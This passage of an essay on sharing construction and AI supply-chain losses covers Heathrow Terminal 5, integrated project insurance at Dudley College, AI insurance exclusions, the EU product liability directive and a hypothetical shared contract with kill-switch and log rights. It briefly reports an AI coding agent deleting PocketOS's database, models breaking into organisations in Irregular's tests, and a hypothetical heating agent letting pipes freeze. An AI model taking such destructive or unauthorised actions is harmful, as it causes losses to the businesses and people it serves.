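| Too little staff training | British Airways | No |
| Testing and familiarisation cut short | British Airways, in response to BAA's delays | No |
| No regular joint meetings before the opening | BAA and British Airways | No |

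The T5 Agreement bound BAA and its suppliers, but not British Airways, which was BAA's customer and would run its flights from the finished terminal. The airline's position was similar to that of a deployer, which must make a product work with its own staff after the builders have tested it.

The committee blamed most of the problems on poor communication between the two companies or on British Airways' training and testing. That is a little harsh on the airline, since BAA's delays had reduced the time for both training and testing. But British Airways' chief executive, Willie Walsh, had known about problems and discussed a postponement before the opening. BAA's chairman, Nigel Rudd, told the same committee that nothing had indicated a need to postpone. Rudd may have been protecting his company. If he was right about what BAA knew, the airline's worries had not reached the people who could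 have acted on them. Only weeks earlier, a BAA director had promised that the baggage system would "work perfectly on day one".

*They think its all over it is now Heathrow Terminal 5* (2009) offers two explanations. One is the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that in complex, tightly connected systems, small faults will sometimes combine in ways nobody foresees. The other is that both companies trusted the technology too much and neglected the people who had to use it. The second fits the evidence better, because the need to train staff was foreseeable and the companies began joint operations meetings only after things had gone wrong.

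British Airways already stood to lose a great deal from a bad opening, so it probably did not need to share BAA's costs in order to care. It needed a forum where both companies could compare what they knew and decide whether to delay. They created one afterwards, with daily and weekly meetings of senior managers. *Building* reported at the time that BAA's chief executive, Colin Matthews, accepted that the companies had failed to work together effectively. The Civil Aviation Authority, the airport's regulator, wrote in *Through Airport Passenger Experience* (2009) that their joint planning had since improved dramatically. Its survey also found that passengers were less satisfied with the parts of a journey that involved several service providers, notably baggage.

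### Why fault-based insurance fits badly with a no-blame clause

BAA could afford to cover its suppliers' losses. Partners without such an owner may not be able to rely on their existing insurance, because most of it pays only if somebody was at fault.

Suppose a structural engineer specifies beams that are too weak, and replacing them costs £500,000. Under a conventional contract, the owner can claim against the engineer, and the engineer's professional indemnity insurer pays if it accepts, or a court decides, that the engineer was negligent. Under a no-blame clause, the owner has given up that claim, so the insurer owes nothing. The partners must cover the £500,000 between them, even though the engineer has paid for insurance against this kind of mistake.

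The policy's other conditions can discourage openness too. Liability policies commonly forbid a customer to admit fault without the insurer's consent. An engineer who tells the partners that the beams are wrong is doing what they want, but may be putting the policy at risk. If the customer signs away the insurer's right to pursue the other firms and doesn't tell the insurer, the insurer may refuse to pay.

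Claims by outsiders cause less difficulty, because the no-blame clause does not affect them and the insurance works as usual.

The American and Australian contracts that preserve insured claims give the partners access to the insurance money, but leave them arguing about blame after the most expensive mistakes, when they most need to cooperate on repairs. Dudley College instead bought a different kind of insurance.

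### Dudley College's single policy

The college wanted a centre, called Advance II, for teaching modern building methods, with a five-storey teaching block and an adjoining hangar. Knutt, in *Integrated project insurance*, describes it as the official trial of one of three new ways of buying construction work in the British government's 2011 to 2015 strategy. Several earlier projects had hoped to use the method, and the Cabinet Office published guidance on it in July 2014.

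Dudley's alliance had six members. The industry body Constructing Excellence (2016) lists them as the college, the builder Speller Metcalfe, the architects Metz, the structural engineers Pick Everard, and two firms responsible for building services and engineering coordination. It names another nine firms, including those that provided the steelwork, cladding and lifts, only as key suppliers. Its *Dudley College Advance 11 Alliance* gives the contract value as £11.685 million.

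Under integrated project insurance, the members agree on a target cost and share any overrun up to an agreed sum, called the excess, as in car insurance. The insurer pays for any overrun above that, up to a limit, without anyone having to prove that a member was careless. The policy also replaces many of the separate ones the firms would normally buy for the project, and covers latent defects after the building is finished. If the roof starts leaking in the fourth year, the college has to show that there is a defect of the kind the policy covers, but doesn't have to find out whether the architect or the builder caused it.

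The earlier example of a £100 million target and a £5 million fee shows how this differs from the other arrangements. The capped alliance splits overruns equally until the contractors have lost their fee. In the second row, the owner takes all the risk and, for simplicity, guarantees the whole fee. In the third, the owner and contractors split the £5 million insurance excess equally, and the insurer pays the rest. All figures are in millions of pounds and exclude the insurance premium.

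| Arrangement | Owner pays if the work costs 105 | Contractors keep | Owner pays if it costs 115 | Contractors keep | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped alliance | 107.5 | 2.5 | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Owner takes the risk, as at Terminal 5 | 110 | 5 | 120 | 5 | 0 |
| Integrated project insurance | 107.5 | 2.5 | 107.5 | 2.5 | 10 |

Insurance makes a bad result much easier to bear but weakens the reason to avoid one. Suppose the project is on course to cost 115 and somebody finds a way to save 4. In each of the first two arrangements, the owner gains the 4 and will press for the change. Under the insured version, the insurer gains all of it, so neither the college nor its builders have a direct financial reason to make the change, and the insurer, which does have one, is not on site.

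This is why the method includes independent assurers. One examines the design and its technical risks, and the other the target cost and the finances. They report before the insurer commits and follow the project during the work, so the insurer does not have to rely on what the members tell it.

An insurer's interest in the target differs from the owner's. A target that is too low makes an overrun more likely, and the insurer loses money. The insurer has no reason to object to a target that is too high, because it makes a claim less likely, though it also makes the contractors' bonus easier to earn. The financial assurer can therefore stop a team from setting an unrealistically low target, but the owner still needs its own benchmark to detect an inflated one.

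The insurer also gives up its right to recover money from the members. Without that waiver, it might pay the college for the weak beams and then try to make the engineer repay it. That risk would give the members reason to collect evidence against one another as soon as a problem appeared. Firms outside the alliance, such as the nine suppliers, may not have the same protection.

The waiver also weakens a firm's financial reason to admit mistakes. In the earlier example of a faulty pipe joint, a firm that bore 10 per cent of overruns did better to admit its mistake if it saw more than a 10 per cent chance of having to pay for it later. When defects are insured and the insurer cannot sue, that chance falls close to zero unless hiding the fault amounts to fraud, so the firm would save its share of the repair by keeping quiet. With little threat of a claim, its reason to speak up has to come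 from its partners, its reputation and the technical assurer's inspections.

### The results, and why few have copied them

According to Thomas's *IPI Model in Action*, Advance II finished 6.5 per cent below its investment target. If that target was close to the contract value, the saving was about £760,000. The building met 99 per cent of the college's criteria for success, opened in time for the autumn intake, and uses half as much energy as the college's earlier Advance building. The team tested the building and proved that it worked before handing it over, which BAA and British Airways failed to do at Heathrow.

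These are good results for the college, but they are a weak test of the insurance. Thomas describes the model as "successfully stress tested", but an insurer has no overrun to pay for when a building finishes below its target cost. The trial cannot show whether an insurer would pay a large claim promptly or look for a reason to refuse. The alliance's members and promoters also wrote most of the published accounts. Clemson openly acknowledges, in *How IPI turned collaboration from a buzzword into successful project delivery*, having worked on the team.

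The college was satisfied enough to use the method again for its Institute of Technology. Constructing Excellence's *Dudley College Institute of Transformational Technologies* (2022) lists finishing below the target cost as one of the aims, and the college puts the final cost at about £58 per square metre below the government's standard figure. That is a saving of perhaps 2 or 3 per cent for a college building, which is respectable for a project that ran into the pandemic. *Dudley College of Technology*, a government case study, reports more than 1,100 students there in one academic year.

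A second project from the same client is encouraging, but it falls short of the widespread use the government had in mind. UKGBC, a British body for sustainable building, says the insurance will cost no more than existing premiums once it is in general use. An early client cannot count on that, because it has to pay the assurers and arrange a special policy for perhaps a single building, and its contractors will probably keep paying for the annual policies they need on other jobs. The client must also choose its team before it has a firm price, which makes many public bodies uncomfortable.

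Insurers need claims from many projects to know what to charge, but most clients will want to see the insurance work elsewhere before they buy it. A few successful buildings with no large overruns give neither side much evidence.

### AI losses in insurance policies in 2026

Insurers have little record for AI either, and in 2026 many of them have been withdrawing cover. Until recently, most business policies neither mentioned AI nor excluded it, which the law firm Fenwick calls "silent AI" in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*. If a company's AI tool caused a kind of loss the policy covered, the company could at least argue that the insurer should pay.

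By April, *Silent alarm* (Insurance News, 2026) was reporting moves to "shut down AI exposures", and *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers preparing to exclude the risk in August. According to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), exclusions are spreading through both general liability policies, which cover injury and damage to others, and policies for professional mistakes. Most customers have not checked whether their policies have changed.

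Erin Kenneally, who follows this market, says most companies have not bought AI policies and insurers are removing AI from ordinary cover faster than they are adding it. Hinton (2026) says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* that standard security controls did not help in 92 per cent of AI incidents. That would be a serious problem for insurers, which usually manage cyber risk by requiring such controls. But Kenneally's new company sells evidence for pricing AI risk, so it benefits if underwriters believe their current methods fail.

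Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the wording of AI exclusions in insurance policies, and notes that companies now use AI for tasks ranging from marketing to screening job applicants. If a policy excludes every loss "arising out of" AI, an insurer might refuse a claim over an advertisement because AI drafted one sentence of it. A narrower exclusion might apply only where the AI's output directly caused the harm.

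Agents make this harder. Cyber insurers have spent years defining what counts as a hack, and Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes how agents are raising new questions about when insurers should pay. PocketOS's own agent deleted its data by sending Railway a valid request with a valid token. A policy that covers only attacks by intruders might not pay for that deletion, while one that covers accidental data loss probably would, unless it had an AI exclusion. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, suggests that such disputes may already be forming.

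Such exclusions leave a deployer in a worse position than the engineer with the weak beams. The engineer's insurance doesn't pay out because the partners chose to waive their claims. A deployer may not have waived any claims, but its own policy excludes AI and its suppliers' terms cap what it can recover from them, so it bears nearly the whole loss even if a supplier was clearly at fault.

Some new companies are selling cover to fill the gap. Harbor, a start-up in San Francisco, plans to monitor every AI agent that a customer runs, block harmful actions before they happen and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Its role resembles that of the assurers at Dudley, except that Harbor can intervene. A monitor that recognised the deletion request at PocketOS could have stopped it within those nine seconds. But Harbor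 would see only what the customer's agents do, and would know little more than the customer about how the model provider had trained the model. Harbor has raised $10 million, which would cover little if several large customers had claims in the same month.

### One faulty model, many claims

That possibility worries insurers because insurance only works if most customers don't have losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing £1 million to an AI failure in any given year. It expects ten losses a year, or £10 million, so it must charge each company at least £10,000 a year. If the failures are unrelated, more than 20 losses will occur in fewer than one year in 500, and a moderate reserve will keep the insurer safe.

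If all 1,000 companies use the same model, and a single fault in it would hit them all, each company's risk is still 1 per cent and the average loss is still £10 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in most years and owes £1 billion in a year when the fault occurs. Covering that would take 100 years of premiums at £10 million a year.

Real failures fall between these cases. A new version of a model can reach thousands of deployers on the same day, and at Irregular one kind of fault affected several AI companies. But the PocketOS deletion also depended on a stray token and backups in the wrong place, and many other companies used the same model without losing a database. An insurer can therefore reduce the danger by requiring separate backups and limits on what agents may delete, and it can cap its payout for any one event.

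Pooling losses between the firms in a supply chain does not protect a model provider from a fault that affects many pools. BAA carried the risk for only one terminal, whereas a model provider might join 1,000 pools and take a 10 per cent share of the losses in each. Each contract might look harmless, but a fault that cost every pool £1 million would leave the provider owing £100 million at once.

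## European product liability law: each firm answers for the whole loss

Governments can make AI firms answer for one another's mistakes without waiting for them to sign a shared contract. European law lets an injured person claim the whole loss from any one of the firms liable for it, and that firm must then recover what it can from the others. This is the main alternative to voluntary pooling, and its one large advantage is that it protects people who never signed a contract.

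The rules come from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law and covers products that come onto the market after 8 December 2026.

Suppose an energy company gives its customers an AI agent that controls their heating. The agent carries the energy company's brand, but a tool provider built it, using a model from a model provider. In January, a customer who is leaving for two weeks tells the agent to save as much money as possible. The agent turns the heating off. A pipe freezes and bursts, and the water does €40,000 of damage to her floors and furniture.

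### Software makers as manufacturers

The customer has a claim because software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a device in her home or in the cloud. She has to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it, what other products they will connect to it, and whether it keeps learning after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer whose product can develop "unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm this causes, and warnings cannot make a defective product safe. A heating agent that lets pipes freeze to save money would probably be defective, since customers will predictably ask it to save money.

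The case would be weaker if the agent had only advised her to turn off the heating. The preamble excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, from the definition of a product, so the firms could argue that the advice was information and therefore not a product. That argument is harder to make when the agent takes the action itself.

| Firm | Why it may be liable | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
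| Energy company (deployer) | It put its own brand on the agent, which makes it a manufacturer | The agent was not defective |
| Tool provider | It made the agent, and answers for a faulty model it built in | Nobody could have discovered the defect at the time |
| Model provider | Its model was defective and made the agent defective | The tool provider's design or instructions caused the fault |

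If the energy company had left the tool provider's brand on the agent, it would probably not be liable under the directive unless it had substantially modified the product. The directive puts losses mainly on the firms that make the technology, whereas most AI contracts leave them with the deployer.

The model provider's defence could be strong, because tool providers decide what a model may do and write many of its instructions. In this case, the model provider could argue that the tool provider should have set a minimum temperature. The customer could reply that a safe model would have accounted for the risk of pipes freezing. A court would have to decide whether one bad decision makes a general-purpose model defective, and the directive gives little guidance on this.

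A firm can defend itself by showing that the most advanced knowledge available, not just its own, could not have revealed the defect. AI firms will be tempted to use this defence because they often learn of a model's unexpected behaviour only after release. But they also publish reports of models taking actions nobody asked for, which makes it harder to call such behaviour undiscoverable.

Manufacturers also cannot usually escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after sale. They remain liable for defects caused by updates they control, or by their failure to supply an update needed for safety. A model provider that can change its model at any time will therefore stay responsible for much longer than a builder who has handed over a finished building.

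### Collecting from one firm

If all three firms are liable, they are jointly and severally liable, so the customer can claim the full €40,000 from the energy company, the only one she has heard of. The energy company can then claim the other firms' shares from them under national law. Suppose a court assigns 50 per cent of the loss to the tool provider, 30 per cent to the energy company and 20 per cent to the model provider. The energy company recovers €20,000 from the tool provider and €8,000 from the model provider, and pays the remaining €12,000 itself.

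If the tool provider has gone bankrupt, the remaining firms have to pay its €20,000 share. Without joint and several liability, the customer would lose that money.

No contract can limit what the firms owe the claimant, and national law may not set a ceiling either. The new rules also abolish the €500 deductible for property damage (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Her claim is not reduced because someone else contributed to the damage, such as a hacker who exploited a weakness in the agent. Her own carelessness can reduce it, for instance if she ignored a safety update.

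The obvious objection is that a firm with a small part in the accident may have to pay for all of it. Model providers are often the richest firms in the chain, and an American one cannot easily avoid a European claim, because its importer or authorised representative in the EU is liable too. A rich firm that expects to pay for its partners' mistakes has a reason to choose careful partners, but a model provider has thousands of customers and can see little of what they build. It may find it cheaper to raise prices for everyone, or to stop selling to small tool providers that could not repay their share.

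### Evidence and openness

The customer cannot inspect the agent's software, so the directive helps her get evidence. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, a court must order the firm she is suing to disclose the relevant evidence it has. This can include new documents that explain its records. If the firm refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the case is still too technical for her to prove, she need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. One example the European Union gives is a claim that would require her to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

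The order covers only evidence that the defendant has at its disposal. The energy company may have no logs from inside the model, so the customer has a reason to sue the model provider as well. The energy company also needs those logs to defend itself and to seek recourse. The law firm Reed Smith advises companies to secure access to such evidence in their contracts.

Having to disclose documents in court might discourage firms from writing down what goes wrong. A judge could see an engineer's email warning that the agent ignores frost. Reed Smith points out that in many member states even messages to a company's in-house lawyers lack protection. Alliance partners who share reports of near misses would create more such documents, and a no-blame clause would not stop an injured person from obtaining them.

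Liability without fault reduces this danger somewhat. In a negligence case, proof that a firm knew about a defect can decide the outcome. Under the directive, the firm pays for the defect whether it knew or not, so it gains more by finding and fixing it than by staying ignorant. The main exception is a firm that hopes to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, because its own records may prove otherwise.

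### National laws are running late

A directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states have to pass by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that, with less than four months to go, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another 12 countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known public progress.

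Germany's parliament scheduled a vote for 8 October, according to Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, and a press release that week, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), announced that the law had passed. Sweden will miss the deadline. Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee backed a law due to start on 1 January 2027. Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament as of 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

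These delays matter because people generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has adopted it. An Austrian whose pipe burst in January might have to rely on the old law and argue about whether software is a product.

The national laws will also differ slightly, although the directive is meant to make them uniform. Finland does not let firms argue that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany does, except for genetically engineered products. Finland and Sweden have drafted looser tests for when a case is too difficult for the injured person to prove. Courts may find these tests incompatible with the directive.

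The starting date could also cause arguments about AI. Agents already on the market stay under the old law unless they are substantially modified, which makes them new products. A tool provider that replaces the model inside an existing agent may have made such a modification if the new model creates dangers not foreseen in the original risk assessment.

### PocketOS would have no claim

The directive would not have helped PocketOS even if an agent had deleted its database in Paris in 2027, because only people, not companies, can claim under it. It also covers lost data only if the data was not used for professional purposes, and PocketOS's bookings were entirely professional.

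The rule for data is stricter than the rule for other property. If a faulty agent destroys a laptop that its owner uses for both work and family, she can claim for the laptop but not for a file on it that she used for both. The European Union says it treats data differently because of the risk of too many lawsuits.

The drivers who found no car waiting would have no claim either, although they are individuals, because a lost booking is a purely financial loss. Even a consumer might recover little after a similar deletion, because data that a firm restores free of charge does not automatically count as a loss.

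If an AI agent deleted a family's only copy of ten years of photographs, the family could claim at least the cost of recovering them. The technical fault might be the same as the one at PocketOS, and the same 48-hour delay would have prevented both losses. If liability is meant to make firms prevent such faults, it makes little sense for it to depend on whose data was lost.

The usual justification is that companies can protect themselves through contracts and insurance. That is reasonable for a bank, but PocketOS was in no position to negotiate with Anthropic, and many insurers now exclude AI from their cover. The directive leaves other national liability rules in place, but in practice a business like PocketOS depends mostly on its contracts. The organisations that AI models broke into during Irregular's tests could not claim under the directive either.

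### Written agreements under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act does require some contracts between AI firms. Under Article 25, a firm that provides a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses who can borrow money, must have a written agreement with the suppliers of its models, tools and other components. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

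Article 25 also shifts the provider's duties to a deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. The original provider must still cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

Such agreements could help firms combine what they know before an accident, as construction partners do when they review one another's drawings. But a coding agent like the one at PocketOS would not normally be high-risk, so the agreements would not normally cover it. A resource owner chosen by the deployer would often fall outside them too, because it supplies no part of the AI system. Article 25 also does not regulate how firms divide a loss, so a supplier could promise excellent documentation and still cap its liability at a few months' fees.

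Companies will also have to wait for these agreements to become compulsory. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that a package of amendments known as the AI omnibus delayed a core part of the Act. In its original proposal, the European Commission allowed until December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

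### The AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, which could have helped businesses as well as consumers. It would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a firm's fault had caused what the AI did. A European company in PocketOS's position would have had less to prove, but it would still have needed a national law that covered its kind of loss, because the directive would not have created a new right to compensation.

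The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify European law. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to revive it. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a law that would also cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that Europe already had a full set of rules in the AI Act. But the AI Act mainly lets regulators fine companies and restrict their products, and these penalties don't compensate people who have lost money.

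Stanciuc also cites a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Such a framework would cover the most dangerous models, but not an agent that deletes a small company's bookings by mistake.

### Whoever can prevent the loss most cheaply

The economic argument for making particular firms pay is strong. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, and the economist Steven Shavell later analysed how different liability rules affect how much care people take. Suppose a firm spends *x* on precautions, which leaves an expected loss of *L*(*x*). Society does best when the total, *x* + *L*(*x*), is as small as possible. A firm that must pay for the whole loss bears the same total, so it has an incentive to take the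 right amount of care. A firm that pays only part of the loss will tend to spend too little on precautions.

This works well when only one firm can help prevent the loss. It is harder when several can, because each euro of loss can fall on only one of them. If the law makes the energy company pay for everything, the tool provider has no direct reason to improve the agent. If the firms split the loss, each has too little reason to prevent it, which is the problem Holmström found in teams.

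Recourse based on fault can avoid this problem. Suppose burst pipes cost €100,000 a year across all the energy company's customers. The tool provider could prevent €90,000 of that with a minimum-temperature check that costs €40,000 a year. The table compares four ways of dividing the €90,000 between the three firms.

| How the firms divide the loss | What the tool provider saves by adding the check | What it pays for the check | Does it add the check? |
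|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, each firm pays for its own precautions | €30,000 | €40,000 | No |
| Equal shares, with precautions shared too | €30,000 | €13,333 | Yes |
| By fault, and the court sees that the check was missing | €90,000 | €40,000 | Yes |
| By fault, but the court cannot tell and splits the loss equally | €30,000 | €40,000 | No |

The law works best in the third row. The tool provider has to pay because it left out a worthwhile precaution, and it has a stronger incentive to take it than under either form of pooling. The other two firms don't have to monitor or negotiate with the tool provider.

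In the fourth row, poor evidence leads to the same result as crude pooling, except that the firms have also paid for lawyers. This seems likely to happen often with AI. A missing temperature check is easy to identify, but a court would struggle to say whether different training would have made the model more cautious. Expert evidence on that question could easily cost more than the model provider's €8,000 share of one flooded house. In such cases, the firms would do better to agree on their shares in advance and pay for precautions together.

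Courts cannot make a firm pay money it does not have. A start-up with €50,000 in the bank has little financial reason to prevent a €5 million loss, because it would go bankrupt after paying a small fraction of it. Shavell called such firms "judgment proof". Joint and several liability protects the injured person from the start-up's insolvency, but it makes the start-up more careful only if its richer partners insist on care or require it to buy insurance.

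Calabresi also suggested that when nobody knows who can prevent a loss most cheaply, the loss should fall on the party best able to find out and arrange for the right firm to act. For a heating agent, that is probably the tool provider, which deals with both the model provider and the energy company. At PocketOS nobody was well placed to do this, since the deployer had chosen the hosting company but could not change its software.

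Making deployers strictly liable for everything their agents do would be simpler, but Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) warn in *Law at the Speed of AI* that it could discourage deployers from using agents at all if they have no practical way to manage and insure the risk. They use this argument to promote their own system for registering agents, but the spread of AI exclusions in insurance policies makes the concern more credible.

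### Proposals for compensation funds

Some proposals would rely less on proving who caused the harm. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) argues that existing law can handle most AI cases, but that dividing responsibility is hard when one company supplies the data, another trains the model, and others adapt and deploy it. It suggests lawmakers could borrow from American schemes for toxic waste, vaccines and nuclear power.

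Superfund, the toxic waste programme, makes the firms that contributed to a polluted site pay to clean it up. Hilbert describes each firm as liable for its share unless it can prove otherwise. An AI version would spare injured people from tracing a fault through several companies, and would give firms a reason to keep records that could clear them.

Superfund is also notorious for long and expensive lawsuits between the companies sharing a bill. Those companies can at least argue about how many barrels each dumped. No comparable measure exists for how much a model's training and a tool provider's instructions each contributed to a frozen pipe, so a similar system for AI might produce even more litigation.

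The vaccine fund avoids most of these disputes. A tax on every dose pays for it, and people with certain injuries can receive compensation without proving that a manufacturer made a mistake. Hilbert notes that about 60 per cent of its awards are settlements, which the government agrees to without deciding whether the vaccine caused the injury. An AI fund could pay people in months rather than years, and could help when no firm was clearly at fault.

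But a flat tax gives firms little reason to be careful. Suppose an AI fund costs €100 million a year and a model provider with 30 per cent of the market pays 30 per cent of it. If the provider spends €5 million to prevent €10 million of harm, its contribution falls by only €3 million, so it loses €2 million by making its model safer. The fund could charge more for dangerous models, but somebody would have to measure how dangerous each one was. Regulators deal with vaccine safety separately, by testing and licensing every product before sale, but they do not do this for most AI models.

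An AI fund's coverage would also be harder to define than that of the vaccine fund, which deals with a limited number of products and mostly with medical injuries. Harms from AI range from a flooded house to a rejected job application, and a fund that paid for all of them without requiring much proof would attract false claims.

The nuclear scheme, in which all operators contribute to a shared insurance pool, deals better with rare disasters that would bankrupt a single firm. It also gives competitors a reason to watch one another, since each may have to pay for another's accident. This could help among the few companies that train the most powerful models. The scheme would work less well for models that anyone can download and modify, because the firm that caused an accident might never have paid into the pool.

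Hilbert presents these schemes as supplements to ordinary liability, which is the most sensible way to use them. The directive also allows member states to use compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for people who cannot recover damages because no firm is liable or the liable firms are insolvent.

### What the law leaves to contracts

Businesses that lose data, income or customers to a faulty agent will mostly have to rely on what their suppliers promised them. Many of the losses AI agents are likely to cause at work are of these kinds, including nearly all of those at PocketOS.

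The directive also gives firms considerable freedom to divide the losses it covers. It forbids contracts that limit what an injured person can recover, but the ban does not cover liability caps in contracts between firms. Suppose the energy company pays the tool provider €2,000 a month under a contract that caps the provider's liability at six months' fees. If ten pipes burst in one cold week, the energy company may owe its customers €400,000. A court might assign half of that to the tool provider, but if the cap holds under national law, the energy company will recover only €12,000.

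The directive explicitly allows something close to a no-blame clause in one case. A manufacturer may promise a small software company not to seek recourse if the company's component is defective. The European Union wanted to support innovation by small firms, and reasoned that the manufacturer is liable for the whole product anyway. The software company must have fewer than 50 employees and modest revenue or assets, which rules out the leading model providers.

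For larger firms, the directive leaves recourse to national law and does not state whether they can waive it in advance. Firms that want to share losses across an AI supply chain would therefore need to check whether each country's courts would uphold their agreed shares.

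## A shared contract for an AI agent, worked through

The following hypothetical contract divides the business losses that European liability law leaves to the firms behind an AI agent. Its round figures only show how the money would move.

Some customers already share part of the risk with their integrator, the firm that builds and connects their AI agents. The law firm Mayer Brown's guide *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) describes agreements in which the two set a target budget, share any savings and may lower the integrator's rates once costs pass the target. In one example, a company values each second cut from a process at $100 a month and pays the integrator $50 of that. But the model provider and the host keep their own terms, so they have no stake in the target.

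### Four signatories and their money

A European hospital group wants an agent to read referral letters from family doctors, book appointments and close duplicate referrals. It signs one agreement with an agent-software firm (the tool provider), a model provider, and a company that hosts the patient records (the resource owner). They agree on a target cost of €8 million a year. The hospital group also pays the suppliers €1 million in fees.

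| Party | Direct cost per year | Fee at risk | Share of gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | €2.5m | None | 50% |
| Agent-software firm | €2.5m | €500,000 | 25% |
| Records host | €1.7m | €300,000 | 15% |
| Model provider | €0.8m | €200,000 | 10% |
| Patients' fund | €0.5m | None | None |

The suppliers divide their half of any gain or loss in proportion to their fees, and no supplier can lose more than its fee on the project's costs. They all reach that limit when the overrun is €2 million.

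The target includes no allowance for failures, because the suppliers would gain from a generous one. They will probably ask for higher fees instead, but the hospital group can compare those fees with other firms' offers.

The agent-software firm and the host open their books, but the model provider does not. It charges its published price of about €1 million a year and puts a fifth of that at risk. It can also bill the project for any tests it runs specifically for these hospitals.

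A saving could come from cutting the staff who check the agent's work, so the suppliers receive their share only if the agent passes a monthly test. A nurse who does not work on the project writes 200 fictitious referrals containing traps, such as twins with the same initials, and the agent must handle at least 195 correctly. The firms' pay does not depend on how many real faults they report, which avoids rewarding under-reporting. The hospital group holds back half of each year's fee for two years, so that faults discovered after the contract ends can still reduce it.

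### Logs and the power to halt the agent

Mayer Brown advises customers to secure rights to obtain the agent's logs, instructions, tool-use records, model version and test results, and to keep those rights after the contract ends. Under the shared contract, all four parties have these rights for everything the agent does at the hospitals. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents widen existing information gaps between model providers, the firms that build systems and deployers. The host removes patients' names before the other suppliers see a log, unless an investigation needs the names. If the model provider wants to keep a test result confidential, an independent reviewer reads it and tells the others only what affects patients.

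A joint incident board has one member from each party and a senior nurse. Any member can halt the agent at once, but all members must agree before it restarts. Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)* describes a "kill-switch" right that the customer can use even if the supplier disagrees. The suppliers should have this right too, because the model provider may learn of a fault from another customer before anyone at the hospitals notices it.

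While the agent is off, staff make bookings by hand, which costs the project €30,000 a day. A supplier that halts the agent over a false alarm pays only its share of that cost and owes no damages for the lost service. Someone with the authority to act also has to be on duty. ISG's *The Enterprise Is Still in the Multi-Provider Incident Path* (2026), a consultancy's account of failures involving several IT suppliers, reports cases in which hours were lost because nobody on the customer's side could force a decision.

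### Exceptions to the no-blame clause

The parties give up all claims against one another except in these cases:

- a party deliberately hides a fault or withholds a log
- a supplier uses patient records for a purpose the hospital group has not approved
- a party fails to pay what it owes under the agreement

Ordinary carelessness is not an exception, because if it were, the parties could argue about blame after almost every failure. But the firm faces an unlimited claim if one of its engineers discovers a dangerous fault and conceals it.

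Patients don't sign the contract and keep every right to sue, but the fund gives them a quicker route to compensation. A doctor and a lawyer, both independent of the parties, decide each application, and the patient does not have to show which firm caused the harm. The fund can also pay for things a court might not, such as the distress of a long delay, and compensate other third parties, such as a family doctor who has to write hundreds of letters again. Unspent money stays in the fund and doesn't count as a saving, because the partners would otherwise profit by turning patients away.

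If patients' claims exceed the fund, the parties share the excess in the same proportions as an overrun. Each supplier's share is capped at one year's charges, which are €3 million for the agent-software firm, €2 million for the host and €1 million for the model provider. Where product liability law applies, an injured patient can still collect the full amount from one liable firm. The other parties must then repay that firm whatever it paid above its share.

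### A small fault, reported early

For comparison, suppose the hospital group had signed a separate contract with each supplier. Each contract caps the supplier's liability at a year's charges and excludes liability for lost data and knock-on losses. Assume too that each loss below happens in a different year and that everything else costs what the parties expected.

An engineer at the agent-software firm finds that its software drops the second page of some scanned letters. Fixing the fault and rechecking 4,000 letters costs €40,000. Under the shared contract, this is a project cost, and the firm bears €10,000 of it.

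If the firm keeps quiet, missed appointments and repeat clinics will add €400,000 to the project's costs over the year. The firm's share will be €100,000, so it does much better to speak up. Under a separate contract, speaking up would cost it the full €40,000. If it puts the chance of being found out at one in five, and the contract limits what it would then owe to €100,000, keeping quiet would cost it only €20,000 on average.

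The records host might notice the missing pages first. Investigating them costs €5,000 in staff time. Under a separate contract, the host would cover that cost itself and gain only goodwill. Under the shared contract, the project reimburses the host, which also saves about €53,000, its share of the avoided loss.

### Two parts that fail together

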